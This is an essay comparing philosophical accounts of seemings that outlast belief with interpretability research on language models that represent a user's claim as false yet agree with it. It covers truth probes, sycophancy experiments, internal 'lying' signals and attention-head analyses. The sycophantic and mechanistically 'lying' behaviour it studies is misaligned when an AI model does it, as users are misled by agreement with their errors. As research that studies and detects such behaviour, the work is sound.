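# Language models that represent the truth but answer falsely, and the comparison with persistent seemings

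## Background: seemings, truth probes and false answers

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a drawing of two equal lines that look unequal. One line ends in arrowheads, the other in fins that splay outwards, and the line with the splayed fins looks longer. It still looks longer to a viewer who has measured both lines and firmly believes they are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) uses the illusion as an analogy for reasoning about a paradox, where a premise may still seem true to a person who has identified it as false and rejected it.

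Something that looks similar happens in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In one example, a user writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney and asks whether that is right. The model agrees, yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity marks the claim as false. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) uses this example to introduce the problem, but its experiments use quiz questions.

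Both cases involve a conflict over a single proposition. In the illusion, a person has a false appearance and a true belief, whereas the Sydney exchange pairs a correct internal reading with a false answer, which is neither an appearance nor a belief.

### Seeming, belief and assertion

A seeming is a state in which a proposition appears true to a subject, whether or not the subject believes it. The two lines produce a perceptual seeming. An intellectual seeming rests on understanding rather than the senses. For example, the claim that a square cannot have five sides seems true to anyone who understands it. Philosophers disagree about what such states are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis took intuitions to be simply opinions, Peter van Inwagen suggested that some of them are tendencies that make a belief attractive, and George Bealer took them to be a distinct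 kind of conscious episode that can outlast the matching belief.

To believe something is to regard it as true. People hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them at any given moment, such as the belief that they have heads. Many philosophers think of a belief as a stored representation, but one that must also be ready for use in inference and in working out how to get what one wants, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains. Others emphasise patterns of behaviour, such as a readiness to assent or surprise at contrary evidence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, believing a claim typically disposes one to act as if it were true.

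Assertion is the act of claiming that something is the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, Gottlob Frege held that an assertion is the outward sign of a judgement, and that a judgement is the step from entertaining a thought to acknowledging it as true. The outward sign can appear without the judgement, as in a lie, which is an insincere assertion.

A passenger is sitting in a stationary train when the train on the next track pulls out. It seems to her that her own train is moving, but she looks at the platform on the other side and believes that it is not. Her son keeps asking on the phone whether she has left yet, and to please him she tells him that her train is moving. The seeming and the assertion have the same content, and the belief contradicts both. But the seeming does not explain the assertion, because she would have told him the same thing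 even if her train had not seemed to be moving.

### How a language model gets from text to an answer

A language model extends a text one token at a time. It first splits the input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The model maps each identifier to a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. For instance, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

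A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) examined two models in which each token has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. Information passes only forwards through the text, so the hidden state for the first word of a sentence does not depend on the words that follow. Anything the model computes about a whole statement must therefore be in the hidden states for its last word, its full stop or some later token.

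After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into an output score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token i with score z_i has probability exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. A rule then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The model appends that token to the text and repeats the process. When the question calls for YES or NO, the stated answer depends on which of the two tokens the rule picks, and the logit margin is the difference between their output scores.

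This procedure can produce a false sentence without any conflict inside the model. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the". Since Pluto was once the smallest planet, "smallest" is a likely next word. Once the model has chosen it, few true continuations remain, and GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false. Random drawing can also produce false sentences, because it occasionally picks an improbable token that commits the rest of the sentence to an error.

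After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it on human preferences. In the usual method, as Keller and Eisenmann describe it, people rate the model's outputs by how well they match the behaviour the developer wants, and further training makes the preferred kind of output more frequent. If the raters tend to like replies that agree with them, the training will reward agreement, including agreement with their mistakes.

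Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's false claim or dropping a correct answer when the user objects. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) concerns the second form, in which the model retracts a correct answer after the user mildly disagrees. But the word also applies to a model that doesn't know the correct answer. If a user says the capital of Australia is Sydney, which is a natural guess, a model that has never learned the capital will agree simply out of ignorance.

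Experimenters therefore first try to establish what the model gets right without pressure. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) asks a model each question once neutrally and once under pressure, then sorts the trials by whether the neutral answer was correct and whether the model kept it under pressure. A model that gives up a correct answer may have yielded despite knowing better, but if its neutral answer was wrong, it had no correct answer to abandon. The same model can start out correct in one language and wrong in another.

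Other papers use different and possibly stricter filters. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and counts a question only if the model answers it correctly both before and after the options are swapped, which removes many lucky guesses. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines sycophancy in the strict sense as agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false. To approximate this, its dataset keeps only facts that the chat version of the study's smallest model (half a billion parameters) judges correctly. The larger models presumably know those facts too, but the filter does not check each model.

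### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. To build one, a researcher labels a list of statements true or false, feeds each one to the model, and records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token (often the last token), without changing the model. Each hidden state is a list of numbers, and predicting the statements' labels from these numbers is an ordinary problem in statistics.

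The standard tool is logistic regression. It assigns each hidden state h the score

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a statement's score depends on how far along that direction its hidden state lies.

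In this invented example, a hidden state holds only two numbers, and fitting the probe to four statements about cities gives w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. The researcher then tries the probe on chemistry, a topic it was not trained on.

| Statement | Label | Hidden state (invented) | w·h + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | true | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Osaka is in Japan | true | (3, 2) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
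| Lima is in Norway | false | (−1, 1) | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Cairo is in Peru | false | (0, 2) | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| *Held-out topic* | | | | |
| Hydrogen has atomic number 1 | true | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Helium is a gas at room temperature | true | (1, 2) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Iron is a gas at room temperature | false | (0.4, 1) | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| Gold has atomic number 3 | false | (0, 1) | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The held-out topic matters because a probe trained on statements about some cities can do well on other cities for reasons unrelated to truth in general. For example, it may have learned which city names tend to appear near which country names.

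With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies three of the four chemistry statements correctly, because the true statement about helium scores below 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Both true chemistry statements score higher than both false ones, so the AUC is 1.0 despite the helium error. If the iron statement had scored 0.45, one of the four true–false pairs would be in the wrong order and the AUC would fall to 0.75.

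Now suppose the user claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the hidden state at the end of that claim is (−0.5, 1.5). The total is −2.5 and the score is 0.08, so the probe marks the claim as false. Fitting moves the probe's scores towards the labels. The model's own confidence, if it has any, plays no direct part in the fitting, so the 0.08 is not a measure of that confidence.

A probe may also learn the wrong feature of its examples. Most sycophantic replies agree with the user, so a probe meant to detect sycophancy may detect agreement instead. In the training data of *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a professor states a belief and the assistant responds. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the professor is right and the assistant honestly agrees, so a probe that has learned only agreement misclassifies them. *Scaling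 Laws for Safety Probes* uses a similar control, pairing examples in which the pressure and the assistant's reply are identical and only the truth of the user's claim differs.

Truth probes of this kind date from the early 2020s. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, trained a small neural network on the hidden states for five topics at a time, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% depending on the model, while prompting a model with a few worked examples to label the statements did little better than chance. Burns and colleagues (2023) used no labels. Their method takes contrasting pairs of statements, such as a sentence and its negation, and looks for a direction along which the two members of each pair lie far apart. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, noted that both kinds of probe generalised poorly, the first even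 to sentences containing "not", and built cleaner sets of simple, uncontroversial statements. Besides logistic regression, they tried a simpler method that subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones to get a direction. (In the invented city data above, this gives (3, 0), so the two methods give different directions.) In the larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish–English translations with more than 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark then added the direction to the hidden states of false statements to test whether the model would label them true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats falsehoods as confidently as real truths, the 13-billion-parameter model reached 0.85 with a direction from city statements and their negations, and 0.97 for the reverse change, from true to false.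 Because their statements were all uncontroversial, however, the experiments cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

It is not obvious why a program trained to predict text should contain such a direction. Azaria and Mitchell guessed that truth helps with prediction. For example, a statement that the sun orbits the Earth is more likely than the reverse to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed that such a mechanism can work. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, and only much later learned to separate true from false along a direction, which improved its predictions. They found a similar pattern in pretrained models, but the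 evidence for the full two-stage course of learning comes from the one-layer model.

### What counts as a dissociation

"Truth signal" is a neutral name for what a truth probe reads about a statement. A dissociation is a case in which the model's stated answer conflicts with the truth signal. More exactly, let s(p, c) be the probe's score for proposition p in context c, and let t be the cut-off. There is a dissociation if the model affirms p in c when s(p, c) is below t, or denies p in c when s(p, c) is above t.

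The probe score and the model's answer must concern the same proposition, which is easy to get wrong with negations. If a user doubts that the answer is Canberra and the model replies "Yes, that's right", the model has denied that Canberra is the capital. A high score for "Canberra is the capital" therefore conflicts with the reply, despite its "Yes". The score and the answer must also come from the same context. Suppose a researcher reads the probe on the bare sentence about Sydney and compares it with an answer the model gave after pressure from a user. The two may differ because the user's message changed both the truth signal and the answer. In that case, the signal and the answer agree within each context, and there is no dissociation in either.

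The definition does not require the truth signal to be correct, so a model also shows a dissociation when it states the truth while its probe reading indicates the falsehood.

A dissociation also does not settle whether the model uses the signal. A probe shows that a researcher can read some information from a hidden state, but later layers may not use it. The intervention by Marks and Tegmark is evidence that a model uses such information when it labels plain statements and no user is pressing it to agree.

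Whether the signal is a belief, a seeming or neither is a separate question. On the representational account, a belief must be available for inference and planning, and a probe's success does not establish that the signal is. On Bealer's account, a seeming must be a conscious episode, and a probe gives no evidence about whether the signal is one. Pandey avoids the issue by using even "lying" in a purely mechanistic sense, for a signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, with no claim about intent or conscious knowledge.

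Researchers and philosophers can interpret a dissociation in at least three ways. Perhaps the model registers that the claim is false and a later part of the computation overrides this, as Pandey concludes from a study of attention heads. Perhaps the signal is a belief, and the model's false answer is a lie, compliance, or part of a role it is playing. Or perhaps the model withholds nothing, and the apparent conflict comes from a badly placed threshold or a misinterpreted probe.

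Whether any of this resembles the measured lines depends partly on three things: whether the truth signal stays fixed while the model states the opposite; whether a model ever rejects what it represents, as the viewer with the ruler rejects how the lines look; and whether the lasting state can be the false one.

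## Why philosophers hold that a seeming can outlive the belief

George Bealer argued from an example that, unlike the Müller-Lyer illusion, does not involve eyesight. His example was the naive comprehension axiom, the principle that every condition determines a set, which is a collection regarded as a single object. For instance, the condition of being a planet determines the set of planets. Bealer reported that the axiom still seemed true to him although he knew it to be false.

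### A disproved axiom that still seems true

More exactly, the axiom is that for any condition φ there is a set y such that, for every x,

x ∈ y if and only if φ(x),

where "x ∈ y" means that x is a member of y. Bertrand Russell found a condition for which no such set can exist. Most sets are not members of themselves (the set of planets is not a planet), so let φ(x) be the condition "x is not a member of x", or x ∉ x.

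1. By the axiom, there is a set R such that, for every x, x ∈ R if and only if x ∉ x.
2. This holds for every x, so it holds for R: R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R.
3. If R is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. That is a contradiction, so there is no such set.
4. The axiom implies that there is one, so the axiom is false.

The axiom is the proof's only assumption about sets, so anyone who keeps ordinary logic has to give it up. Yet a reader who has followed all four lines may still find the axiom as obvious as before. Some things meet a given condition and others do not, and it is hard to see why those that do should fail to form a collection.

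Bealer's argument has three premises:

1. It seems to Bealer that every condition determines a set.
2. Bealer does not believe that every condition determines a set, because he knows the paradox.
3. If seemings were beliefs, Bealer would believe whatever seemed true to him.

It follows that seemings are not beliefs. A person can also believe something without its seeming true. Bealer, for example, believed many mathematical theorems because he had seen the proofs, though they seemed to him neither true nor false.

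The argument is valid, and a single example is enough to refute the claim that every seeming is a belief. But a critic can say that the axiom no longer seems true to Bealer and he only remembers how it used to strike him, or that he has not completely stopped believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument explicitly assumes that the person's beliefs do not contradict one another, an assumption some philosophers reject. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only that some seemings are not beliefs, which leaves open what a seeming is.

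### Opinions, inclinations and presentations

David Lewis held that intuitions are simply opinions. If so, a person who gives up the opinion also gives up the intuition. Some psychologists and philosophers refine this view by counting only beliefs formed without conscious inference, and Kirk Ludwig counts only those formed purely through competence with the concepts involved. Both versions still require a belief, which Bealer says he lacks, so they face the same difficulty as Lewis's view. Lewis's view is attractive because it needs no mental states beyond the familiar ones, but its defenders have to explain away Bealer's report.

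Peter van Inwagen suggests that some intuitions are tendencies towards a belief, which explains much better how a seeming can outlive the belief. A tendency can remain when something prevents its usual effect, just as a wine glass packed in foam is still fragile. Bealer might likewise still be inclined to accept the axiom but refrain because of the paradox. However, not every disposition to believe is an intuition. Someone who would believe that there is a dog nearby if she turned her head is in a sense disposed to believe it, but she has no intuition that it is there. Ernest Sosa therefore required that the disposition rest merely on understanding the proposition.

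Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009), in *Intuitions Are Inclinations to Believe*, defend a view of this kind and use the set axiom as evidence for it. They ask which attitudes a person can hold towards a proposition while giving it no credence. Saying "I suspect that it is raining, but I give the idea no credence" is incoherent, but a person can coherently say that they find the axiom intuitive and give it no credence. So an intuition can persist after a person has lost all confidence in its content, not just outright belief in it.

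They argue that a person must give a proposition at least some credence to use it as a premise. Bealer cannot properly use the axiom in a proof, however obvious it looks to him. If he did use it, some other attitude, such as a suspicion or a remaining partial belief, would have to be at work. On their account, an intuition influences what a person comes to believe without being part of what she believes.

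Bealer holds that a seeming is a conscious episode, not a belief or a disposition, and Michael Huemer holds a similar view. Bealer describes how one of De Morgan's laws, such as the equivalence of "not both p and q" with "not p or not q", may at first seem neither true nor false, but after a moment's reflection just seems true. Elijah Chudnoff writes instead of a state that presents a proposition as true, and Bengson (2015), in *The Intellectual Given*, develops this idea by comparing intuition with perceptual experience. Bengson separates such presentations from seemings, partly because "it seems to me that p" can report other things, as when people say "it seems the shop is shut" only to be cautious. But a presentation still counts as a seeming in the broad sense.

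On these accounts the seeming normally produces the inclination to believe, which is why the two often occur together. Bealer adds that a woman may have the intuition about sets when someone asks her to consider the axiom, but not while she is driving home in heavy traffic, although she is disposed to believe the axiom throughout. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux answer that intuitions need not be conscious at every moment, just as a refrigerator light that is on whenever anyone looks need not always be on.

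If a seeming is a different kind of state from a belief, it can outlast the belief, but that difference doesn't explain why it would. Hopes also differ from beliefs, and many fade when a person learns that what they hoped for can't happen. Explaining why the seeming persists requires knowing what produces it and why the proof doesn't affect that process.

### Whether the seeming outlasts the inclination

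Bealer's example is consistent with both a distinct seeming and a resisted inclination to believe. Telling them apart requires a case in which the proposition still appears true but the inclination to believe it has gone. Paul Boghossian thinks the Müller-Lyer illusion is such a case. He argues that a viewer with long experience of the illusion may lose any inclination to believe that the lines differ in length, even though they will still look different.

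In *Boghossian, Müller-Lyer, the Parrot, and the Nazi*, Timothy Williamson accepts that someone who knows about the Müller-Lyer illusion no longer believes the lines are unequal. But he argues that Boghossian has given no evidence that she has lost the disposition to believe it. Her visual system may still produce that disposition while she inhibits it because she knows the lines are equal, and she can resist a disposition and still have it. The appearance is also less fixed than Boghossian supposes. Williamson cites experiments in which various cues, and possibly habituation, weakened the illusion, sometimes almost to nothing. If experience can weaken both the appearance and the disposition, there is no obvious reason to think that the disposition disappears first.

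Boghossian also points out that pigeons, parrots and even insects are subject to the illusion, though we should hesitate to credit them with dispositions to believe. Williamson replies with the case of Alex, a grey parrot with over 90 vocalisations. When researchers showed Alex two lines of different colours and asked which was bigger, he named the right colour about 80% of the time. Williamson thinks it would be perverse to deny that Alex had beliefs. More generally, experimenters infer that an animal experiences the illusion from the fact that it acts as if one line were longer, and acting on a proposition is a standard sign of belief. So these experiments cannot show that an animal has the appearance without a disposition to believe.

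Bengson gives an intellectual example in which Professor Smith, a physicalist, is committed to denying that zombies are possible. A zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that lacks consciousness. Zombies still strike Smith as possible when she considers the matter, but she trusts her theory so completely, and such intuitions so little, that she no longer feels any temptation to believe that they are. If this description is coherent, a person can have an intuition without a conscious inclination to believe it. Bengson grants that an unconscious inclination may remain, but replies that an intuition is a conscious state and so cannot be identical with an unconscious one.

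He also describes the reverse. Dr Jones accepts that new evidence refutes his theory of why the Rocky Mountain locust disappeared, and the theory no longer strikes him as true. He still feels drawn to it because he badly wants it to be right, though he doesn't realise this. The case is a good objection to the claim that any inclination to believe is an intuition, but a weak objection to Sosa's view, because Dr Jones's inclination comes from a wish and not from understanding.

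Professor Smith is therefore the important case, and Bengson stipulates that she is no longer tempted. Williamson reports that when he looks for an intellectual seeming in himself, he finds only a conscious inclination to believe, so he would presumably say that Professor Smith either still has a faint inclination or no longer has the intuition. Introspection seems unlikely to settle this disagreement. But the two agree on enough to show that the lasting state need not be a belief the person accepts on reflection.

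### Stubborn beliefs and divided minds

Marcus William Hunt objects that persistence does not distinguish seemings from beliefs. He doubts that intuitions generally persist. A committed utilitarian may eventually stop feeling that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and a materialist may stop finding philosophical zombies conceivable. Some beliefs, on the other hand, are very stubborn. Prejudices often survive good evidence against them, as do smokers' favourable beliefs about smoking. An attitude that persists despite contrary evidence might therefore be an unusually stubborn belief.

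A defender of Bealer can reply that Bealer needs only a few persistent intuitions. Hunt answers that persistence must be widespread to separate intuitions as a class from beliefs, since it might belong only to, say, mathematical intuitions. That is fair if the aim is to classify all intuitions, but a single intuition that persists without belief would still refute the claim that every intuition is a belief.

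Bealer also claimed that beliefs are much easier than intuitions to change by illegitimate means. He thought that appeals to authority, cajoling or intimidation could make a person believe almost anything for a while, but could not change intuitions in the same way. Experiments support Hunt against Bealer on this point, because the order and wording of questions affect what intuitions people report. An intuition that resists a proof may therefore still change when the question is rephrased.

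His most serious point is that the attitude for and the attitude against could both be beliefs. It may be incoherent to believe p and also believe not-p, but people are sometimes incoherent. If Bealer is incoherent in this way, the second premise of his argument is false.

Quilty-Dunn, in *Believing in Perceiving*, develops a version of this reply for perception. He defends a theory, dating back to Thomas Reid, that a perceptual experience consists of a sensory state and a belief caused by that state. Illusions that persist after the viewer recognizes them seem to refute this theory. In an Ames room, which is distorted to disguise distance, a woman looks nearly twice as tall as a man even to a viewer who knows that he is standing farther away. Berit Brogaard concludes from such cases that visual seemings "clearly are not belief states", because a person can believe one thing while the opposite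 visually seems true to her.

Quilty-Dunn answers that the viewer has two beliefs. Her senses automatically produce the belief that the woman is much taller, and she can neither observe this process nor cancel it. Through conscious reasoning she forms a second belief, which she endorses, that the woman isn't much taller. The automatic belief counts as a belief because it plays the characteristic role of one, which includes affirming a proposition and being able to serve as a premise in inference. It is still a belief even though circumstances may block some of these effects. He also cites experiments suggesting that people passively accept a proposition when they entertain it, and then use it in inferences even while sincerely denying that they accept it.

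Someone who extended the divided-mind reply to the set axiom would say that understanding the axiom automatically produces a belief in it, and that this belief remains alongside the considered belief that the axiom is false. Quilty-Dunn's own argument is about perception, where the automatic process is much easier to identify.

The dispute then depends on whether a belief can be insensitive to evidence. Brogaard's argument works if the viewer would have given up a real belief on learning how the room was built. Helton (2015), in *Two Worlds, One Mind*, argues that the viewer would at least have been able to give it up. The reasoning is that people ought to revise any belief that conflicts with sufficiently strong evidence available to them, but they ought to revise only what they are capable of revising, so every belief must be capable of rational revision. The Müller-Lyer appearance does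 not meet this condition, and so is not a belief, since even perception researchers who have seen the figure many times still see unequal lines.

Helton's condition is weaker than it may sound. It leaves room for beliefs that confirmation bias keeps in place, because their owners could still revise them. It does exclude some acceptances based on religious faith, and she is willing to accept that result. Someone who finds it obvious that these are beliefs will take it as a reason to reject her condition. Quilty-Dunn identifies beliefs mainly by what they do, while Helton adds a requirement on how they can change, and the illusion alone cannot show which of them is right. (The same choice of criteria arises for language models.)

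Two experiments in *Do Whales Have Hair?* (2025), with 500 and 274 participants, provide independent evidence that the same person can hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time. The experimenters varied how easily their questions brought the relevant knowledge to mind, on the hypothesis that accessible knowledge helps people to be consistent. The results make the divided-mind reply more credible in general, but the reply fits Bealer's case less well because he considers the axiom and its refutation together. If he had only failed to connect them, the four-line proof should have resolved the conflict.

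### Childhood theories that adults have rejected

Psychologists have looked for something similar in people who have learned science. Young children tend to think that the sun goes round the Earth and that plants are not alive, and later they learn otherwise. If the old theory remains active after that, it should interfere with judgements that contradict it, whereas a theory that had been replaced should not.

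Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested this in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012). They asked 150 undergraduates to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as possible. The statements covered ten fields, including astronomy, evolution, genetics and mechanics, with five concepts in each field and four statements for each concept. Bonar, in *Science Fact or Fiction*, gives these examples:

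| Statement | Childhood theory | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Steel is denser than foam | true | true |
| Foam is denser than brick | false | false |
| Ice is denser than water | true | false |
| Cold pennies are denser than hot pennies | false | true |

The two theories give the same answers about steel and foam but different answers about ice and pennies. The statements share a predicate and half of them are true, so a preference for answering "true" cannot explain a difference in responses between cases where the theories match and cases where they conflict.

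In all ten fields, students were slower and less accurate when the theories disagreed. The average delay was almost half a second, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. The effect appeared for 86% of the 50 concepts.

*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) gives fuller figures for a conference version with 65 students. The average response took 3.32 seconds when the theories agreed and 3.77 seconds when they disagreed. Average accuracy across the fields fell from about 84% to 63%. In evolution it fell from 72% to 47%, which suggests that many students had never given up the childhood theory there. Such errors are not evidence that a seeming has outlived a belief. The delays on correct answers are more relevant, and in nine of the ten fields a significant delay remained after the researchers removed the wrong answers.

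The students with the best overall scores were especially slow on the conflicting statements. This is evidence against the explanation that students had learned the counterintuitive facts less well and so took longer to recall them. Another study found that even biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals. Unfamiliar examples may also slow people down. Coral is a less typical living thing than a fish, so a person might hesitate over it even if no childhood theory influenced them.

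Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the same 200 statements to 104 younger adults and 48 older ones, whose average age was 65. Among correct answers, the delay was 0.36 seconds for the younger group and 0.69 for the older. The older group was slower overall, so its longer delay need not mean that the conflict grows with age; as a share of each group's average response time, the delays were roughly 10% and 12%. More importantly, four additional decades of life had not removed the delay. The ten science professors in the older group were more accurate than the others but still had a delay of 0.46 seconds, though their expertise covered only some of the ten fields.

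Teaching makes people more accurate but doesn't eliminate the delay. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, gave 138 undergraduates a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter. Each tutorial addressed common misconceptions, for instance by explaining that algae are alive and comets are not. In the subject taught, the accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 percentage points to 4. The delay fell only from 138 milliseconds to 101, and it fell equally in the subject the students had not studied, so practice probably caused the change. The students seem to have become better at choosing the scientific answer while still being slowed down by the intuitive one.

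Brain imaging provides similar evidence. In one study that Shtulman and Harrington describe, volunteers watched two balls of unequal size fall. Those who correctly judged it natural for the balls to fall at the same rate still showed increased activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area neuroscientists associate with detecting errors and conflict. People with Alzheimer's disease also often return to childlike explanations, such as saying that rain exists so plants and animals have water to drink, even when they have plenty of time to answer.

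All this is good evidence that something with the content of the rejected theory stays active. It is weaker evidence for a seeming in Bealer's sense, because a slow response does not show how anything appears to the person. She may press "false" half a second late even if it never seems to her that the sun goes round the Earth. Either an inclination she resists or one of Quilty-Dunn's automatic beliefs would explain the delay.

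Shtulman and Harrington compare these theories with the Müller-Lyer illusion. The brain may store them in a form that other knowledge cannot alter, but that would make it puzzling that children can revise theories at all. Or everyday life may keep renewing them. People talk about sunsets and warm coats, the sun looks as if it moves, and a coat feels as if it produces heat. This second explanation also fits the comparison with the illusion, since the visual system produces the false appearance again each time someone looks at the lines.

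### Five marks of a persistent seeming

The set axiom and the measured lines share five features, whichever account of seemings is correct. An investigator can look for each feature in a machine.

1. Same content. The proposition that seems true must be the one that the subject rejects. If what seems true to someone is only that every ordinary condition determines a set, Russell's paradox gives her no reason to reject it.

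2. Presence at the same time. The proposition must still seem true while the subject rejects it. A person who finds the axiom obvious on Monday and absurd on Tuesday has changed her mind. For a model, this means reading the internal state in the same context as the rejection.

3. Rejection for reasons. The subject must stop believing the proposition, or come to deny it, because of reasons against it, as the viewer does when she measures the lines. Saying the opposite to please someone is not enough. Whether any model rejects a proposition in this sense is a separate question.

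4. Insulation from that rejection. The subject's reasons change what she believes but leave the seeming in place. Other things may still affect it. Visual cues can weaken the Müller-Lyer illusion, and it may not arise at all for people who grew up among buildings with few sharp corners. Helton makes a similar distinction between a state that some of a person's beliefs cannot rationally influence and a state that none of them can.

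5. A pull towards assent. The seeming must tend to make the subject accept the proposition, even if she resists. In people this can show up as a delay or as errors under time pressure. The pull need not be something she feels, since Professor Smith feels no temptation and may still have an unconscious inclination.

Many philosophers, including Bealer and Bengson, would also require consciousness, which the five marks don't guarantee. A model with all five marks would resemble a person with a persistent seeming only in structure, and whether anything appeared true to it would remain an open question.

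## The view that the model registers the truth and something later overrides it

On this view, a model that agrees with a false claim has already registered that the claim is false, meaning only that it has computed something that differs between false claims and true ones. Hidden states in the middle layers carry this signal, and it stays active, but later layers raise the score for agreement anyway. Pandey calls this view "registered-but-overridden" and contrasts it with "blind agreement", in which a model has learned to please users and does not distinguish their mistakes from their correct beliefs.

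If the view is right, a sycophantic model resembles Bealer considering the set axiom. The truth signal corresponds to his seeming and the false answer to his denial of the axiom, although the model's signal is correct and Bealer's seeming is not. Nobody who works on truth probes appears to have published this comparison, which is reconstructed here from Bealer's account of seemings and the experimenters' descriptions, such as Pandey's conclusion that the models "register the error and agree anyway".

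*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) comes closest, but it concerns answers about pictures. The experimenters showed figures such as the Müller-Lyer drawing to two models and varied what the prompt asked or revealed. The models stopped giving the answers that match the illusion when asked explicitly about the physical fact, but kept giving them when the prompt included information about the illusion or even the true answer. The paper compares this with the way people still see an illusion when they know the truth, but it allows that the models may simply have learned how people describe such figures.

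### False examples in the prompt

The idea of a late override goes back at least to Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt's *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave models up to 40 systematically mislabelled examples of a classification task, such as sorting sentences by sentiment. The models tended to imitate the wrong labels on new items. Halawi and colleagues conjectured that a model in this situation knows the right answer but gives the wrong one.

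They used the logit lens to look for the right answer inside the model. This method converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into output scores as if that layer were the last. It is a stricter test than a truth probe because it finds only information in the form that the model turns into words.

In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples in the early layers, then diverged between layers 13 and 14 on almost every dataset. With wrong examples, the full model's accuracy averaged 37%, but it rose to 48% when the researchers switched off everything after layer 16. With right examples, the same change lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

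Most of the loss in accuracy came from attention. Each attention operation consists of many heads that work in parallel, each adding a vector to a token's hidden state. Halawi and colleagues found five heads in late layers that attended to the wrong labels of similar earlier examples and copied them. Switching off these heads narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correctly and incorrectly labelled examples by 38.9% on average, while switching off five random heads had little effect.

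So late processing can replace a better answer with a worse one. But even the shortened model did much worse with wrong examples than with right ones (48% against 64%), so its middle layers often had not reached the right answer. Copying a pattern of labels also differs from agreeing with a person.

### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey looked for an override in sycophancy, using twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from five developers. In one set of prompts, a user proposes an answer to a quiz question and asks "Am I correct?" The proposed answer is wrong in half the prompts. In another set, the model labels a plain statement true or false. The two sets use different questions, so an attention head cannot matter for both merely because it responds to a particular fact.

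The ranking of heads works as follows. For each head, Pandey averaged the vectors it added to the last token's hidden state when the user was wrong, and subtracted the average when the user was right:

importance = length of (average output for false claims − average output for true claims).

Pandey then ranked the heads in the same way for the plain statements and compared the top K heads in the two rankings, where K is the square root of the model's total number of heads, rounded up. Two random sets of K heads would have about one head in common. Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, had the largest overlap, with 13 of the top 15 heads (87%) in common. Phi-4 had the smallest, at 40%, and the median was 67%.

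These overlaps remained significant when Pandey compared them with random shuffles within each layer, so they are not just a result of important heads clustering in the same layers. They also depended on the task involving a judgement of correctness. When Pandey replaced the plain statements with a task that didn't, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 heads to 5.

A head can appear on the sycophancy list even if it has nothing to do with agreement, because the ranking compares prompts where the user is wrong with prompts where the user is right, regardless of how the model replied. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* makes a similar criticism, that heads chosen this way probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. The overlap is therefore good evidence that models evaluate a user's claim with many of the same components they use for any other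 statement. This counts against the idea that models agree without evaluating the claim, but it doesn't yet locate an override.

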